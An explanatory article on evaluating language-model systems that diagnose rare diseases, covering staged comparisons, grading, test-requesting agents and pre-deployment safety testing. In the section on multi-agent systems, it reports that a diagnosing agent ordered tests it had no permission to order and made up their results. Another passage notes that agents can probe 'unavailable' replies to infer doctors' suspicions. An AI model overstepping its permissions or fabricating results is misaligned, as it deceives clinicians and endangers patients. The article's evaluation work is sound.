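The coverage guarantee also applies only to patients who resemble the calibration cases. If the developer calibrates on published case reports, the stated coverage may not hold on a hospital ward. Because coverage is an average, it could reach 90% even if the sets nearly always include the correct diagnosis for the few hundred most common rare diseases and usually miss it for the others. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for the rarest diseases.

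Prediction sets also need a score for every disease on a fixed list, not just for the ten that a language model names. If the correct disease is missing from a quarter of the model's lists of ten, no threshold can produce sets that contain it 90% of the time.

### Reporting length and dropped diagnoses together

The clearest report of a staged test would give the median number of diseases in the set before and after the results are added, at the same coverage. It would also give the drop rate, the share of patients whose set contained the correct disease before the results but not after. In an invented example with 100 patients, the median set shrinks from 14 diseases to 4.

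| | In the set after results | Not in the set after results |
|---|---|---|
| **In the set before results** | 85 | 5 |
| **Not in the set before results** | 6 | 4 |

Coverage is 90% before the results are added and 91% after, even though the sets are shorter. Comparing only these figures would miss the five patients, out of the 90 whose first set included the correct disease, who lost it from the second set, a drop rate of 5.6%. A hospital might accept this rate if doctors could still see the earlier set, but not if the new set replaced it.

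Estimating the drop rate reliably requires many patients. If someone added laboratory results to the *MIMIC-RD* cases and all 77 diseases in the best model's top ten stayed there, the true drop rate could still be nearly 4%.

### Cases the models may have seen in training

A model trained on a case report may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out from the findings. In a staged comparison, this can raise or lower the measured gain. The added results appear useless if the history alone triggers recall, because the model's first list is already right. If recall happens only once the model is given an unusual laboratory value, the results appear more useful than they are.

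RareArena's cases and most of the rare disease cases in RareLens come from published reports. The RaDaR team used reworded RareArena cases and also tested unpublished hospital records, but they acknowledge that neither step guarantees the model was not trained on the reports. Rao and colleagues used MSD Manual cases that are on a public website.

RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 42.5% on RareArena's screening task and between 48.1% and 84.1% at four hospitals. The higher hospital scores don't show that contamination wasn't a problem, because the two kinds of case differ too much. If a hospital admission record never named the diagnosis, the team gave the model the whole record, which could include far more test results than a screening case.

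A better check is to measure the gain separately for reports published before and after the model's training cutoff. The developer can also replace the key results with values that point to a different disease. A model that still names the original disease may have memorized the report or may be ignoring the results, and either is a reason to distrust its score.

### Telling the model it is a quiz

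In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as written histories and picture captions. They varied only the instructions. They counted a case as correct if the model's three diagnoses included the right disease.

| Instructions | Correct disease first | Correct disease in the three |
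|---|---|---|
| No setting given | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz for radiologists | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care clinic | 52.8% | 59.9% |

Besides mentioning a quiz, the quiz prompt included a statement that rare diseases, and rare forms of common ones, were more likely than usual to be the answer. The top-3 score was 10 points higher with this prompt than with the primary care prompt, although the medical information was identical. In one case, the model listed a glomus tumour of the breast, a very rare growth, first with the plain prompt but did not list it at all with the primary care prompt.

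The model's behavior was reasonable, because rare diseases are more common in quizzes than in clinics. But a score from a quiz prompt doesn't apply to a clinic. Every case in RareArena and in RareLens's diagnostic test is of a rare disease, so a prompt that asks for a rare disease gives the model a correct hint that a doctor with an undiagnosed patient doesn't have.

Framing also affects the comparison between stages. A hint about which diseases are likely should matter most when there is little other evidence, so it will tend to raise the first score more than the later ones and make the added test results look less useful. A developer should describe the real setting in the prompt, such as "a patient in a general hospital clinic", and use the same wording at every stage.

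### Automated grading

Most large tests use a language model to decide whether a list of diagnoses contains the correct disease. Doctors can't easily grade tens of thousands of lists, and a match often depends on wording. RareArena's grader, GPT-4o, was also the best of the ten models tested. RareLens used GPT-5 nano to grade a test that included GPT-5. A grader might favour wording like its own, so one from an unrelated company would be safer.

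Automated graders have agreed well with human reviewers. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5 nano's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97.6% of 500 cases. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, the automated grader matched resident doctors on 93.3% of final diagnoses and 97.4% of lists of possible diagnoses.

Even a small grading error rate can distort a count of dropped diagnoses. Suppose the grader is wrong 2.4% of the time, independently at each stage. A patient whose true outcome didn't change would then have a 4.7% chance of appearing to gain or lose the correct disease. A real drop rate of 2 or 3% could be hard to distinguish from these false changes. False changes may be less common in practice, since a grader that misjudges a disease name once is likely to misjudge it again at the next stage.

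The rule for near misses can change the scores even more. RareArena originally gave partial credit for a broader category that included the correct disease. The RaDaR paper accepted such a category only if it contained fewer than ten diseases, and it used a different selection of cases, with at most three for each disease. In that test, DeepSeek-R1, a newer model built for reasoning, had a top-5 accuracy of 35.5% on the screening task, compared with GPT-4o's original 56.9%. Most of that difference probably comes from the scoring and the choice of cases, so the two results shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

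Near misses are a particular problem in staged tests because added results often turn a broad diagnosis into a specific one. If the grader accepted "Addison's disease" for the boy, the list would already count as correct once the hormone results were added, and the MRI that led to the real diagnosis would not improve the score. The correct answer should therefore be one Orphanet code, fixed in advance, with broader categories counted separately. Doctors should then check every patient whose grade changed between stages, usually a small enough group to review by hand.

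## Letting the model request tests

In a staged comparison, the developer decides which results the model receives and when. A request-based evaluation instead starts with the patient's history and gives the model a result only when it requests one. The model must decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile and which test would best distinguish the remaining diagnoses, a choice it can make badly even if it interprets results well.

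### Choosing between two tests

One way to compare tests is by how much each would reduce entropy on average. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one disease is certain and one bit when two diseases are equally likely. The calculation for a test has three steps:

1. List the possible results and the probability of each.
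2. Work out the candidates' probabilities after each result, and the entropy that remains.
3. Average the remaining entropies, giving more weight to likelier results, and subtract the average from the current entropy.

Suppose that after the hormone tests, the boy with darkening skin has an 80% chance of autoimmune Addison's disease, a 12% chance of adrenoleukodystrophy and an 8% chance of familial glucocorticoid deficiency, another inherited disease. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.92 bits. His doctors could measure very long chain fatty acids or sequence his genes. Suppose the fatty acids are high in every boy with adrenoleukodystrophy and normal in boys with the other two diseases, and that sequencing finds the cause in 90% of boys with either inherited disease and never gives a false positive. All these figures are invented.

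The fatty acid test has a 12% chance of a high result, which would settle the diagnosis. A normal result would leave autoimmune disease at 91% and glucocorticoid deficiency at 9%, with an entropy of 0.44 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.88 × 0.44, or 0.39 bits, so the test removes 0.53 bits on average.

Sequencing has an 18% chance of finding one of the two inherited diseases. If it finds neither, 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.82 × 0.19, or 0.16 bits. Sequencing removes 0.76 bits on average, which makes it the better choice if information is the only criterion.

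But sequencing costs more, can take weeks, and may reveal variants that nobody can interpret. Suppose the developer and a group of clinicians express each test's cost, delay and possible harm as a penalty in bits.

| Test | Average reduction in entropy | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty acids | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Gene sequencing | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The fatty acid test now comes first. If it is normal, sequencing would remove another 0.37 bits of uncertainty on average, which is less than its penalty. A system that followed this rule would then stop testing, leaving a 9% chance that the patient has glucocorticoid deficiency.

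Stopping might be a mistake, because entropy ignores how serious the diseases are. Doubt between two harmless conditions counts as much as doubt between a harmless one and a fatal one. A better rule also weighs the benefit of finding each disease. If a test makes no errors, it is worth doing when the disease's probability times that benefit exceeds the test's total burden. At a probability of 12%, the benefit has to be a little over eight times the burden. A blood test for adrenoleukodystrophy easily meets this threshold, because doctors who know about the disease can monitor the boy's brain and act before the damage spreads.

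### The 2024 experiment with Llama 2

Hager and colleagues ran an early request-based evaluation on the 2,400 patients with abdominal pain in MIMIC-CDM. Each model received the history and could then request a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans until it was ready to diagnose. They also gave the same models all the information at once.

| Model | All information given | Model requests information |
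|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points, and the models skipped tests that guidelines require. WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases. OASST, the best of the three, requested pancreatic enzymes in 56.5% of pancreatitis cases and diagnosed only 44.1% of those patients correctly. The models often made a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan.

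Four hospital doctors also diagnosed 80 of the patients, given all the information from the start. The German residents averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. Models given the same information scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on average. The doctors didn't have to request anything, so the study can't show how much accuracy they would have lost by having to request information.

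These results are now out of date. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called DxEvolve on the same 80 patients. It requested its own tests and scored 90.4%, compared with an average of 88.8% for the doctors, a difference of about one patient. DxEvolve could also look up lessons it had stored from other MIMIC-CDM patients with the same four diseases, an advantage the doctors didn't have.

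### Newer agents and more conditions

Schwethelm and colleagues built a much larger request-based benchmark from MIMIC-Note-Extract, with 10,000 cases of 19 conditions. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It can then read parts of the medical record, examine a body system, or order laboratory tests, scans and other studies such as an electrocardiogram. After ten rounds of requests, it must give a diagnosis.

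The last column of the table covers only pancreatitis. It gives the share of cases in which the model obtained at least one result from each group of laboratory tests the team considered relevant to the disease.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct diagnosis | Requests per case | Relevant tests obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal | 87.9% | 7.0 | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Minimal | 81.9% | 7.2 | 78.7% |
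| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | High | 84.2% | 3.7 | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 83.7% | 5.5 | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Off | 83.6% | 3.6 | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | On | 82.6% | 3.0 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | Off | 51.3% | 9.1 | 3.2% |

The larger models scored 82 to 88%, far above the Llama 2 models. But the prompt named all 19 possible conditions, whereas Hager and colleagues had asked an open-ended question. The team also selected cases whose records contained enough evidence for a diagnosis.

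Gemini 3.5 Flash chose tests sensibly. It requested an electrocardiogram or similar study in 99.6% of heart attack cases but in only 2 to 8% of cases of abdominal and skin conditions. The smallest model made the most requests, but almost a third of them were repeats or went over the limits, so a high number of requests doesn't mean a thorough investigation.

Both models tested with more and less reasoning made fewer requests when they reasoned more. Flash Lite also became more accurate, even though it obtained the relevant pancreatitis tests much less often. With 19 familiar conditions to choose from, a model can often guess correctly from the history and one scan. Skipping tests would be dangerous with rare diseases, where the missing test may be the only one that distinguishes the correct disease from a common one.

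#### Decision2Care and MIRA-v2

MIRA, the agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, questions a simulated patient and orders tests in a virtual hospital record. It has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options in total. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes MIRA-v2, a version that a hospital can run on its own computers.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, compared MIRA-v2 with their own system, Decision2Care, which writes no text. At each step, Decision2Care's decision model gives a probability for every available action, and ordinary software carries out the most probable one. For an individual laboratory test, the model estimates the probability that the test should be ordered now, and the software orders it if that probability is at least 50%. The comparison used 546 emergency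 admissions covering 12 diseases.

| System | Correct diagnosis | Median time | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 93 seconds | $0.04 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92 seconds | $0.13 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100 seconds | $0.15 |

In the original MIRA study, four physicians worked through 290 similar admissions and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. Decision2Care scored 84.6% after Bao and colleagues adjusted for the mix of diseases. The physicians worked from a simulation and had no patient to examine, so they would probably do better on a ward.

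Decision2Care is useful mainly because it records how each test result changed the probabilities. Its top candidate was correct in 71.4% of cases from the history alone and in 93.3% after the tests. On average, the results corrected a wrong top candidate in 22.7% of cases and displaced a correct one in 0.7%. This is good evidence that test results rarely mislead a system choosing among a dozen common diseases.

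Accuracy depended mostly on a few tests. A CT report raised the probability of the correct disease by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for a laboratory order. Removing pancreatic enzyme results from the pancreatitis cases that had them lowered accuracy on those cases by 54 points. Removing routine blood tests from all the cases that had them changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

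The system did worst on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, which was also the disease with the fewest patients. It correctly diagnosed three of the seven, and MIRA-v2 did no better. Seven patients are too few to explain why, but the overall score of 86.5% doesn't show this weakness.

### How agents learn to choose tests

The best sequence of tests for each patient isn't known, so developers usually let an agent try different sequences and reward the ones that work. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a system called LA-CDM this way on MIMIC-CDM. One small language model acts as both a hypothesis agent, which names the most likely disease and rates its confidence, and a decision agent, which requests a test or gives the final diagnosis.

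The training has three parts, which take turns:

1. The hypothesis agent practises naming the correct disease from incomplete records.
2. It earns a reward of log(c) if it is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is its stated confidence. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%, so honest confidence pays best.
3. The decision agent gains points for a correct diagnosis and loses points for a wrong one. It also loses points for each test, in proportion to the test's price.

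The next table compares LA-CDM with an untrained agent and with a model that received every result on record. Accuracy is the average across the four diseases.

| System | Accuracy | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent (ReAct) | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM, no penalty for cost | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM, with the penalty | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Trained model given all results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

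Training made LA-CDM more accurate and reduced the cost of the tests it requested, but it was still 11.5 points less accurate than the model given all the results. Closing that gap would cost over $20,000 in tests for each additional correct diagnosis. A hospital might accept that price for a treatable disease that is otherwise fatal, but not for a mild one.

The cost penalty barely changed average accuracy, but accuracy on diverticulitis, the least common of the four diseases, fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The test group contained few patients with diverticulitis, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, a reward based on average accuracy falls only slightly when an agent stops requesting a test that helps few patients, which would be a serious problem for rare diseases.

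*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a training signal closer to the entropy calculation. It scored each possible test by how much the test raised the logarithm of the correct disease's probability. A test that raises the probability from 20% to 80% scores 2 bits. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average score over many patients equals the expected reduction in entropy. The score requires the patient's diagnosis and the test result, so developers can calculate it only in training, where the agent learns to predict which tests would score well.

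Shen and colleagues' agent reached 93.4% on MIMIC-CDM, close to the 94.2% of a model with all the information. However, choosing tests at random scored 84.8%, higher than LA-CDM's published result. The two systems use different base models, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the high score from random choice suggests that MIMIC-CDM is a weak test of how well a model chooses tests. The agent had only three options (laboratory tests, a physical examination or imaging), and a model trained on the four diseases interpreted the results.

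### Why a team of the best agents did badly

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, divided the MIMIC-CDM task among three agents: one to gather information, one to interpret laboratory values and one to make the diagnosis. They first tested eight models in each role. Then they combined the best model for each role and compared this combination with others on 1,190 new cases.

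The team of winners diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best team and 75.6% for the best model working alone. Bedi and colleagues call this result the "optimization paradox". In 7.1% of cases, the gathering agent stopped before it had essential information. The diagnosing agent sometimes then tried to order tests itself, which it had no permission to do, and made up the results. It made up results in 13.9% of all cases, compared with 0.4% for the best team.

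The paradox arises partly from how the researchers selected the winning agents. They chose the gathering agent for covering many guideline tests with few requests, but this measure had no meaningful correlation with diagnostic accuracy across all 34 systems. An agent chosen for ordering few tests may well stop too soon. The models themselves were capable enough, since the best team of agents used two of the same models with their roles changed.

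These models are old, and newer ones may invent fewer results. Developers should still test the complete system rather than rely on scores for its parts, and they should use ordinary software to check that every result an agent cites came from the patient's record.

### Stopping too early and testing too much

The boy's doctors stopped early, at a diagnosis of Addison's disease, and an agent given full marks for that answer would learn to stop there too.

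High confidence is not a safe reason to stop ordering tests. Decision2Care made 269 diagnoses with at least 70% confidence, and four were wrong. Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report. In one case, the patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder. The agent diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder without ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When the team later added the enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 62%, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

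A safer stopping rule could have the system check all the candidates, including the first, for any serious, treatable disease that is still plausible and has a cheap, low-risk test that hasn't been done. In the boy's case, this rule would have led to the fatty acid test.

Ordering every test is also risky. Laboratories usually set a reference range so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has about a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result. An agent looking for rare diseases could treat each abnormal result as a clue and order more tests.

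Most positive results on tests for rare diseases are false unless the patient's findings already point to the disease. An agent that ordered these tests freely would put some patients through biopsies or months of worry over a disease they don't have.

A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, which is riskier for children. It can also reveal an incidental finding, such as a small harmless lump, that leads to further scans or surgery. MRI avoids this radiation, but a four-year-old may need sedation to lie still. LA-CDM's penalty counts only the price of a test, so it would penalize an MRI under sedation and an equally expensive blood test equally. A system for clinical use needs separate penalties for harm and delay, and clinicians should set them.

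### Tests that nobody ordered

Most of these experiments use old hospital records. When the agent requests a test, the software returns the result if the patient had that test, and otherwise can only reply that the result is unavailable.

This makes it impossible to reward an agent for a better idea than the doctors had. Suppose an agent works through the boy's record from age four and requests a test for very long chain fatty acids. That is the right test, but the record has no result for it, so the agent gets no new information and may settle on Addison's disease, as the doctors did. It would then score the same as an agent that never considered adrenoleukodystrophy.

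Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could learn to skip unnecessary tests but couldn't discover a useful test that the doctors had not tried. Scores for agreement with the doctors have the same weakness, because a recommendation that doesn't match the record could be a mistake or an improvement. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports that three models' test recommendations on MIMIC-IV had hit ratios of only 19 to 26%, although the same models diagnosed 72 to 77% of cases correctly.

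The reply "unavailable" also provides clues to what the doctors suspected, because an agent could request one test after another and see which ones have results. Developers can check for this by replacing each real result with the word "available".

A language model could generate a plausible result for each missing test, but the result would depend on the diagnosis the model is working from. If that is autoimmune disease, it will probably generate normal fatty acid levels for the boy, and if it has been given the true diagnosis, it may make every result fit too neatly. Getting real results requires a stored blood sample or a new study in which patients have the tests.

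### What a rare disease version would need

The three MIMIC-based benchmarks cover 4, 19 and 12 diseases, nearly all of them common reasons for an emergency visit. Standard tests tell most of these diseases apart within hours. Scores of 82 to 92% on these cases are not evidence that an agent can choose tests for someone who might have any of 6,527 rare diseases.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark in which a model or physician requests investigations, each with a price. The paper's own system, MAI-DxO, was four times as accurate as experienced physicians and spent less. But the journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so an agent that always suspected something rare would do well on them and would order far too many tests for ordinary patients.

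A rare disease version would need:

- **Patients with and without rare diseases.** For every patient with adrenoleukodystrophy, there should be several whose adrenal failure has a common cause, so that needless testing lowers the score.
- **An open question.** The prompt should not name the possible diseases, because a short list removes most of the difficulty.
- **The same specialised tests for everyone.** A study could run a fixed set of tests on stored samples from every patient in a group with similar symptoms.
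- **Realistic timing.** A blood count takes hours and sequencing can take weeks. The agent should have to decide what to do while it waits.
- **Separate scores.** Accuracy, missed serious diseases, false positives, cost and physical harm should each have their own figure.

Running every test on every patient would be impractical for thousands of diseases. A developer could start with one presenting problem, such as unexplained adrenal failure in boys. It has few possible causes, and a blood test can detect the one that doctors most need to find early.

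## Safety testing before clinical use

A system that ranks diseases well on average can still harm patients if its few mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals can look for such mistakes in four stages, each giving the system more influence over patient care than the last. Before each stage begins, the team should decide what result would stop the process, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

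| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on the hospital's own records | Whether the system can handle local patients, laboratories and scanners | Whether live data arrive complete and on time | Too many dangerous misses, or a failed stress test |
| Silent trial, which runs the system on current patients but hides its output from those treating them | Performance before anyone knows the diagnosis | How doctors respond to the list | Much lower accuracy than on old records, or data from the wrong patient |
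| Supervised pilot, in which a clinician checks every output | Whether doctors use the system, and common problems | Rare harms, or whether patients do better | A serious harm that the system may have caused |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better or worse than with usual care | Very rare harms, or results at other hospitals | More harm than usual care at a planned check |

### Errors to count separately

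Top-k accuracy treats every wrong list as equally bad. A safety test should count at least four kinds of error.

| Error | How to count it |
|---|---|
| A new result removes the right disease | The drop rate from the staged comparison |
| A dangerous, treatable disease ranks too low | Patients who have such a disease but whose list puts it below an agreed place, such as fifth, or omits it |
| A false rare diagnosis triggers invasive tests | Patients without the disease for whom the list would lead to a biopsy, surgery or a scan under sedation |
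| Unwarranted certainty | Wrong first candidates to which the system gave a high probability, such as 90% or more |

To test for the second error, clinicians have to agree in advance which diseases count, such as adrenoleukodystrophy. Brodeur and colleagues used lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses for 18 teaching cases. From the triage information alone, o1-preview named a median of 92% of these diagnoses per case, but in a quarter of the cases it named 62% or less. Physicians gave the same model a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, so a well-argued list can still omit a dangerous disease.

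The third error is easy to overlook because the system may still have ranked the right disease first. In *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (Scientific Frontline, 2026), one of the researchers says that such a model might still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

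The best published counts of harm from real use come from primary care. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinics' staff, mostly clinical officers with shorter training than physicians, could ask GPT-4o for advice. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 115 cases (7.8%) it included a potentially harmful recommendation. In 37 cases the problem was an omitted critical diagnosis. Staff fully or partly adopted the potentially harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

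*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the high average hid these failures. This is fair, because few people who read only the 99% figure would expect harmful advice in one consultation out of 13.

### Weighting errors by harm

Clinicians and patients can weight each kind of error by how much harm it usually does. The developer then multiplies the number of errors of each kind by its weight and adds the results. In this invented example, two systems have each ranked diseases for the same 1,000 patients.

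| Error | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease removed | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| Dangerous, treatable disease too low | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| False diagnosis leading to invasive tests | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Unwarranted certainty | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total errors** | | **68** | **92** |
| **Weighted harm** | | **1,210** | **815** |

System A makes fewer errors but causes about 50% more harm. If one patient's list has several errors, the developer should count only the most serious one, or the same harm will be counted more than once.

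People will disagree about the weights, so the developer should also report how much a weight would have to change to alter the result. Here, System B is better as long as a dangerous miss has a weight above about 34, which is less than twice the weight of a needless invasive test. Most doctors would probably accept a weight above that threshold. The hospital should also set a separate limit on dangerous misses. Otherwise a system could make up for them by avoiding many minor errors.

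Unweighted counts can mislead in live use too, because they treat minor and serious cases alike. In the Kenyan review, the model's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, compared with the 67 in which staff adopted harmful advice. The model's improvements included adjusting a toddler's dose of an allergy medicine, while its failures included not suggesting a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy.

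### How many patients a safety test needs

A system with a true dangerous-miss rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no such misses in 300 cases. A test of 300 cases with no dangerous misses therefore rules out rates much above 1% at 95% confidence, but not rates just below 1%. With no misses in n cases, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n.

| Cases, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
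|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the requirement. To rule out a rate of 0.1% after one miss, the developer would need about 4,700 cases.

Only patients who have a dangerous, treatable disease count towards these totals, because the model can't miss such a disease in anyone else. If 14.5% of patients had a rare disease, as in *MIMIC-RD*, and one in ten of those had a disease on the hospital's danger list, it would take about 207,000 patients to find 3,000 with a listed disease. That is nearly as many as the 223,452 admitted patients in MIMIC-IV. Running the model ten times on 300 patients is not a substitute for testing 3,000, because the ten runs on each case share whatever makes it easy or hard.

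The 145 *MIMIC-RD* patients have 120 different diseases among them, which leaves too few patients per disease to estimate rates for single diseases. If a disease has two patients and the system diagnoses both correctly, its true miss rate for that disease could still be as high as 78%.

Developers can get usable numbers by pooling diseases that a system is likely to miss for the same reason. One group might be inherited causes of adrenal failure, and another might be diseases that one blood test can detect. Grouping by organ alone may mix easy diseases with hard ones. A group's miss rate is an average, so it can hide a disease that the system always misses. If a group has 30 diseases with ten patients each, and the system misses every patient with one disease and no one else, the group's miss rate is 3.3%.

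A statistical model can partly pool the data by pulling each disease's estimate towards the group average. For a disease with only one or two patients, however, the estimate will be little more than that average, so a specialist should read every dangerous miss individually. The developer should also test the system on at least one recent published case of each disease on the danger list. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it can reveal a disease that the system never names.

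### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the diagnoses to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. The developer checks this by grouping cases by the probability given to the first candidate, then comparing each group's average probability with the share of first candidates that were correct. The figures below are invented.

| Stated probability | Cases | Average stated | Correct |
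|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 100 | 35% | 40% |
| 50–80% | 120 | 65% | 60% |
| 80–95% | 100 | 88% | 75% |
| Above 95% | 80 | 98% | 85% |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases, is 8.6 percentage points. This average obscures the system's overconfidence in the last group, where the stated probabilities imply one or two wrong answers but there were 12. Doctors are most likely to stop considering other diagnoses in these cases.

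Software that shortens a list removes candidates with low probabilities, so calibration matters just as much there. Suppose the system gives 1,000 candidates probabilities between 1% and 5%, averaging 2%. About 20 should be correct. If 60 are, a rule that deletes everything below 5% will remove three times as many correct diseases as the developer expects. The developer shouldn't average calibration over all 6,527 rare diseases, because nearly all have a probability close to zero in any one patient, and even a poor system would look excellent.

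Calibration also depends on how common each disease is among the patients tested, so the hospital has to recheck it on its own patients and adjust the probabilities if necessary.

### When the system should leave the list alone

Sometimes the safest response to a new result is to keep the previous list and explain why. A system should decline to narrow the list if:

- a result or scan is missing, or may belong to another patient
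- two results contradict each other and the difference changes the list
- repeated runs on the same data give clearly different lists
- no candidate explains the findings well, so the right disease may not be on the list at all
- narrowing would remove a dangerous, treatable disease that a cheap, low-risk test could still detect

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes between a model that declines to decide by asking for more information and one that hands the case to a clinician. Requesting a test can move the case forward, while a handover adds to the clinician's workload and can delay care. In the study's synthetic cases, a version of the Qwen model became safer only by giving up some autonomy.

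The developer should report the share of cases the system declined alongside the error rate in the rest, because a system that declined every case would never remove the right disease but would be useless. A miss rate of 0.5% is a better result if the system narrowed the list for 800 patients out of 1,000 than if it did so for only the 100 easiest.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, the developer changes one thing in a real case and checks whether the system responds correctly. The table gives examples based on the boy's record.

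| Change | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the cortisol result | The system reports that it is missing, doesn't invent a value, and keeps the diseases that cortisol would distinguish |
| Convert cortisol from 238.5 nmol/L to 8.6 μg/dL, with the range converted too | The list stays the same |
| Keep the number 238.5 but label it μg/dL | The system flags a probable unit error and doesn't use the value until someone has checked it |
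| Add a scan with another patient's name or number | Ordinary software blocks it before the model receives it |
| Add another patient's blood result under the boy's own number | The system flags a value that doesn't fit his earlier results and suggests a repeat |
| Add a normal ACTH from the same morning | The system shows both results, asks for a repeat and keeps adrenal disease on the list |
| Use a scan from a new scanner, or a result and range from a new laboratory | The list stays nearly the same, or the system declines to narrow it |

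The fifth test is the hardest because neither a doctor nor a model can detect a mislabelled sample from the record if its value is believable. The developer should therefore report which mix-ups the system caught, rather than expect it to catch them all.

Each case also needs several unchanged runs, and a change counts as a failure only if the list differs more than it does among those runs. The developer should test small changes that ought to matter as well, because a model that ignores every small change would pass the unit test above. *ClinicalMC* (2026) sorted 200 language-model errors into categories, one of which was failing to notice slight but important changes, such as small shifts in laboratory results.

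The largest share of safety test cases should have missing results, because real records often lack vital signs or laboratory results. According to Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, ChatGPT Health gave more accurate advice on how urgently patients needed care when a case included either. For scans, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* suggests testing the system, before it can influence care, on images with severe distortion from metal implants and images of anatomy unlike anything in the training data.

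### Subgroup checks

The developer should also count errors separately by age, sex, ethnicity, language, hospital and laboratory. It should do the same for patients with the rarest diseases and for patients who have had few tests. A system that relies on abnormal results may do worst for patients whose doctors never ordered the tests.

Safety tests can easily miss a problem in a small subgroup. In the Kenyan review, harmful advice appeared in 7% of consultations with children under five and 10% of those with patients aged 40 to 59. None of the 14 patients aged 60 or over received harmful advice, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0% for that group. That interval is wrong, because finding no harm in 14 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

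Testing for bias by changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity in otherwise identical cases requires fewer patients, and Ranji reports that ChatGPT Health showed no sex or ethnic bias in written scenarios. But this method can't detect bias that arises because one group's records have fewer test results or shorter notes. Detecting that requires the group's real records.

### Retrospective tests at the hospital concerned

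McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that AI should be tested where clinicians will use it, mainly because a model's results at one hospital may not apply at another. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* is a good template for such testing. The researchers enrolled every eligible patient admitted to an intensive care unit in Shenzhen between April 2025 and March 2026, so they couldn't pick the clearer cases. Three specialists established each diagnosis without seeing the models' answers, and the analysts didn't learn which answers matched until the data were final.

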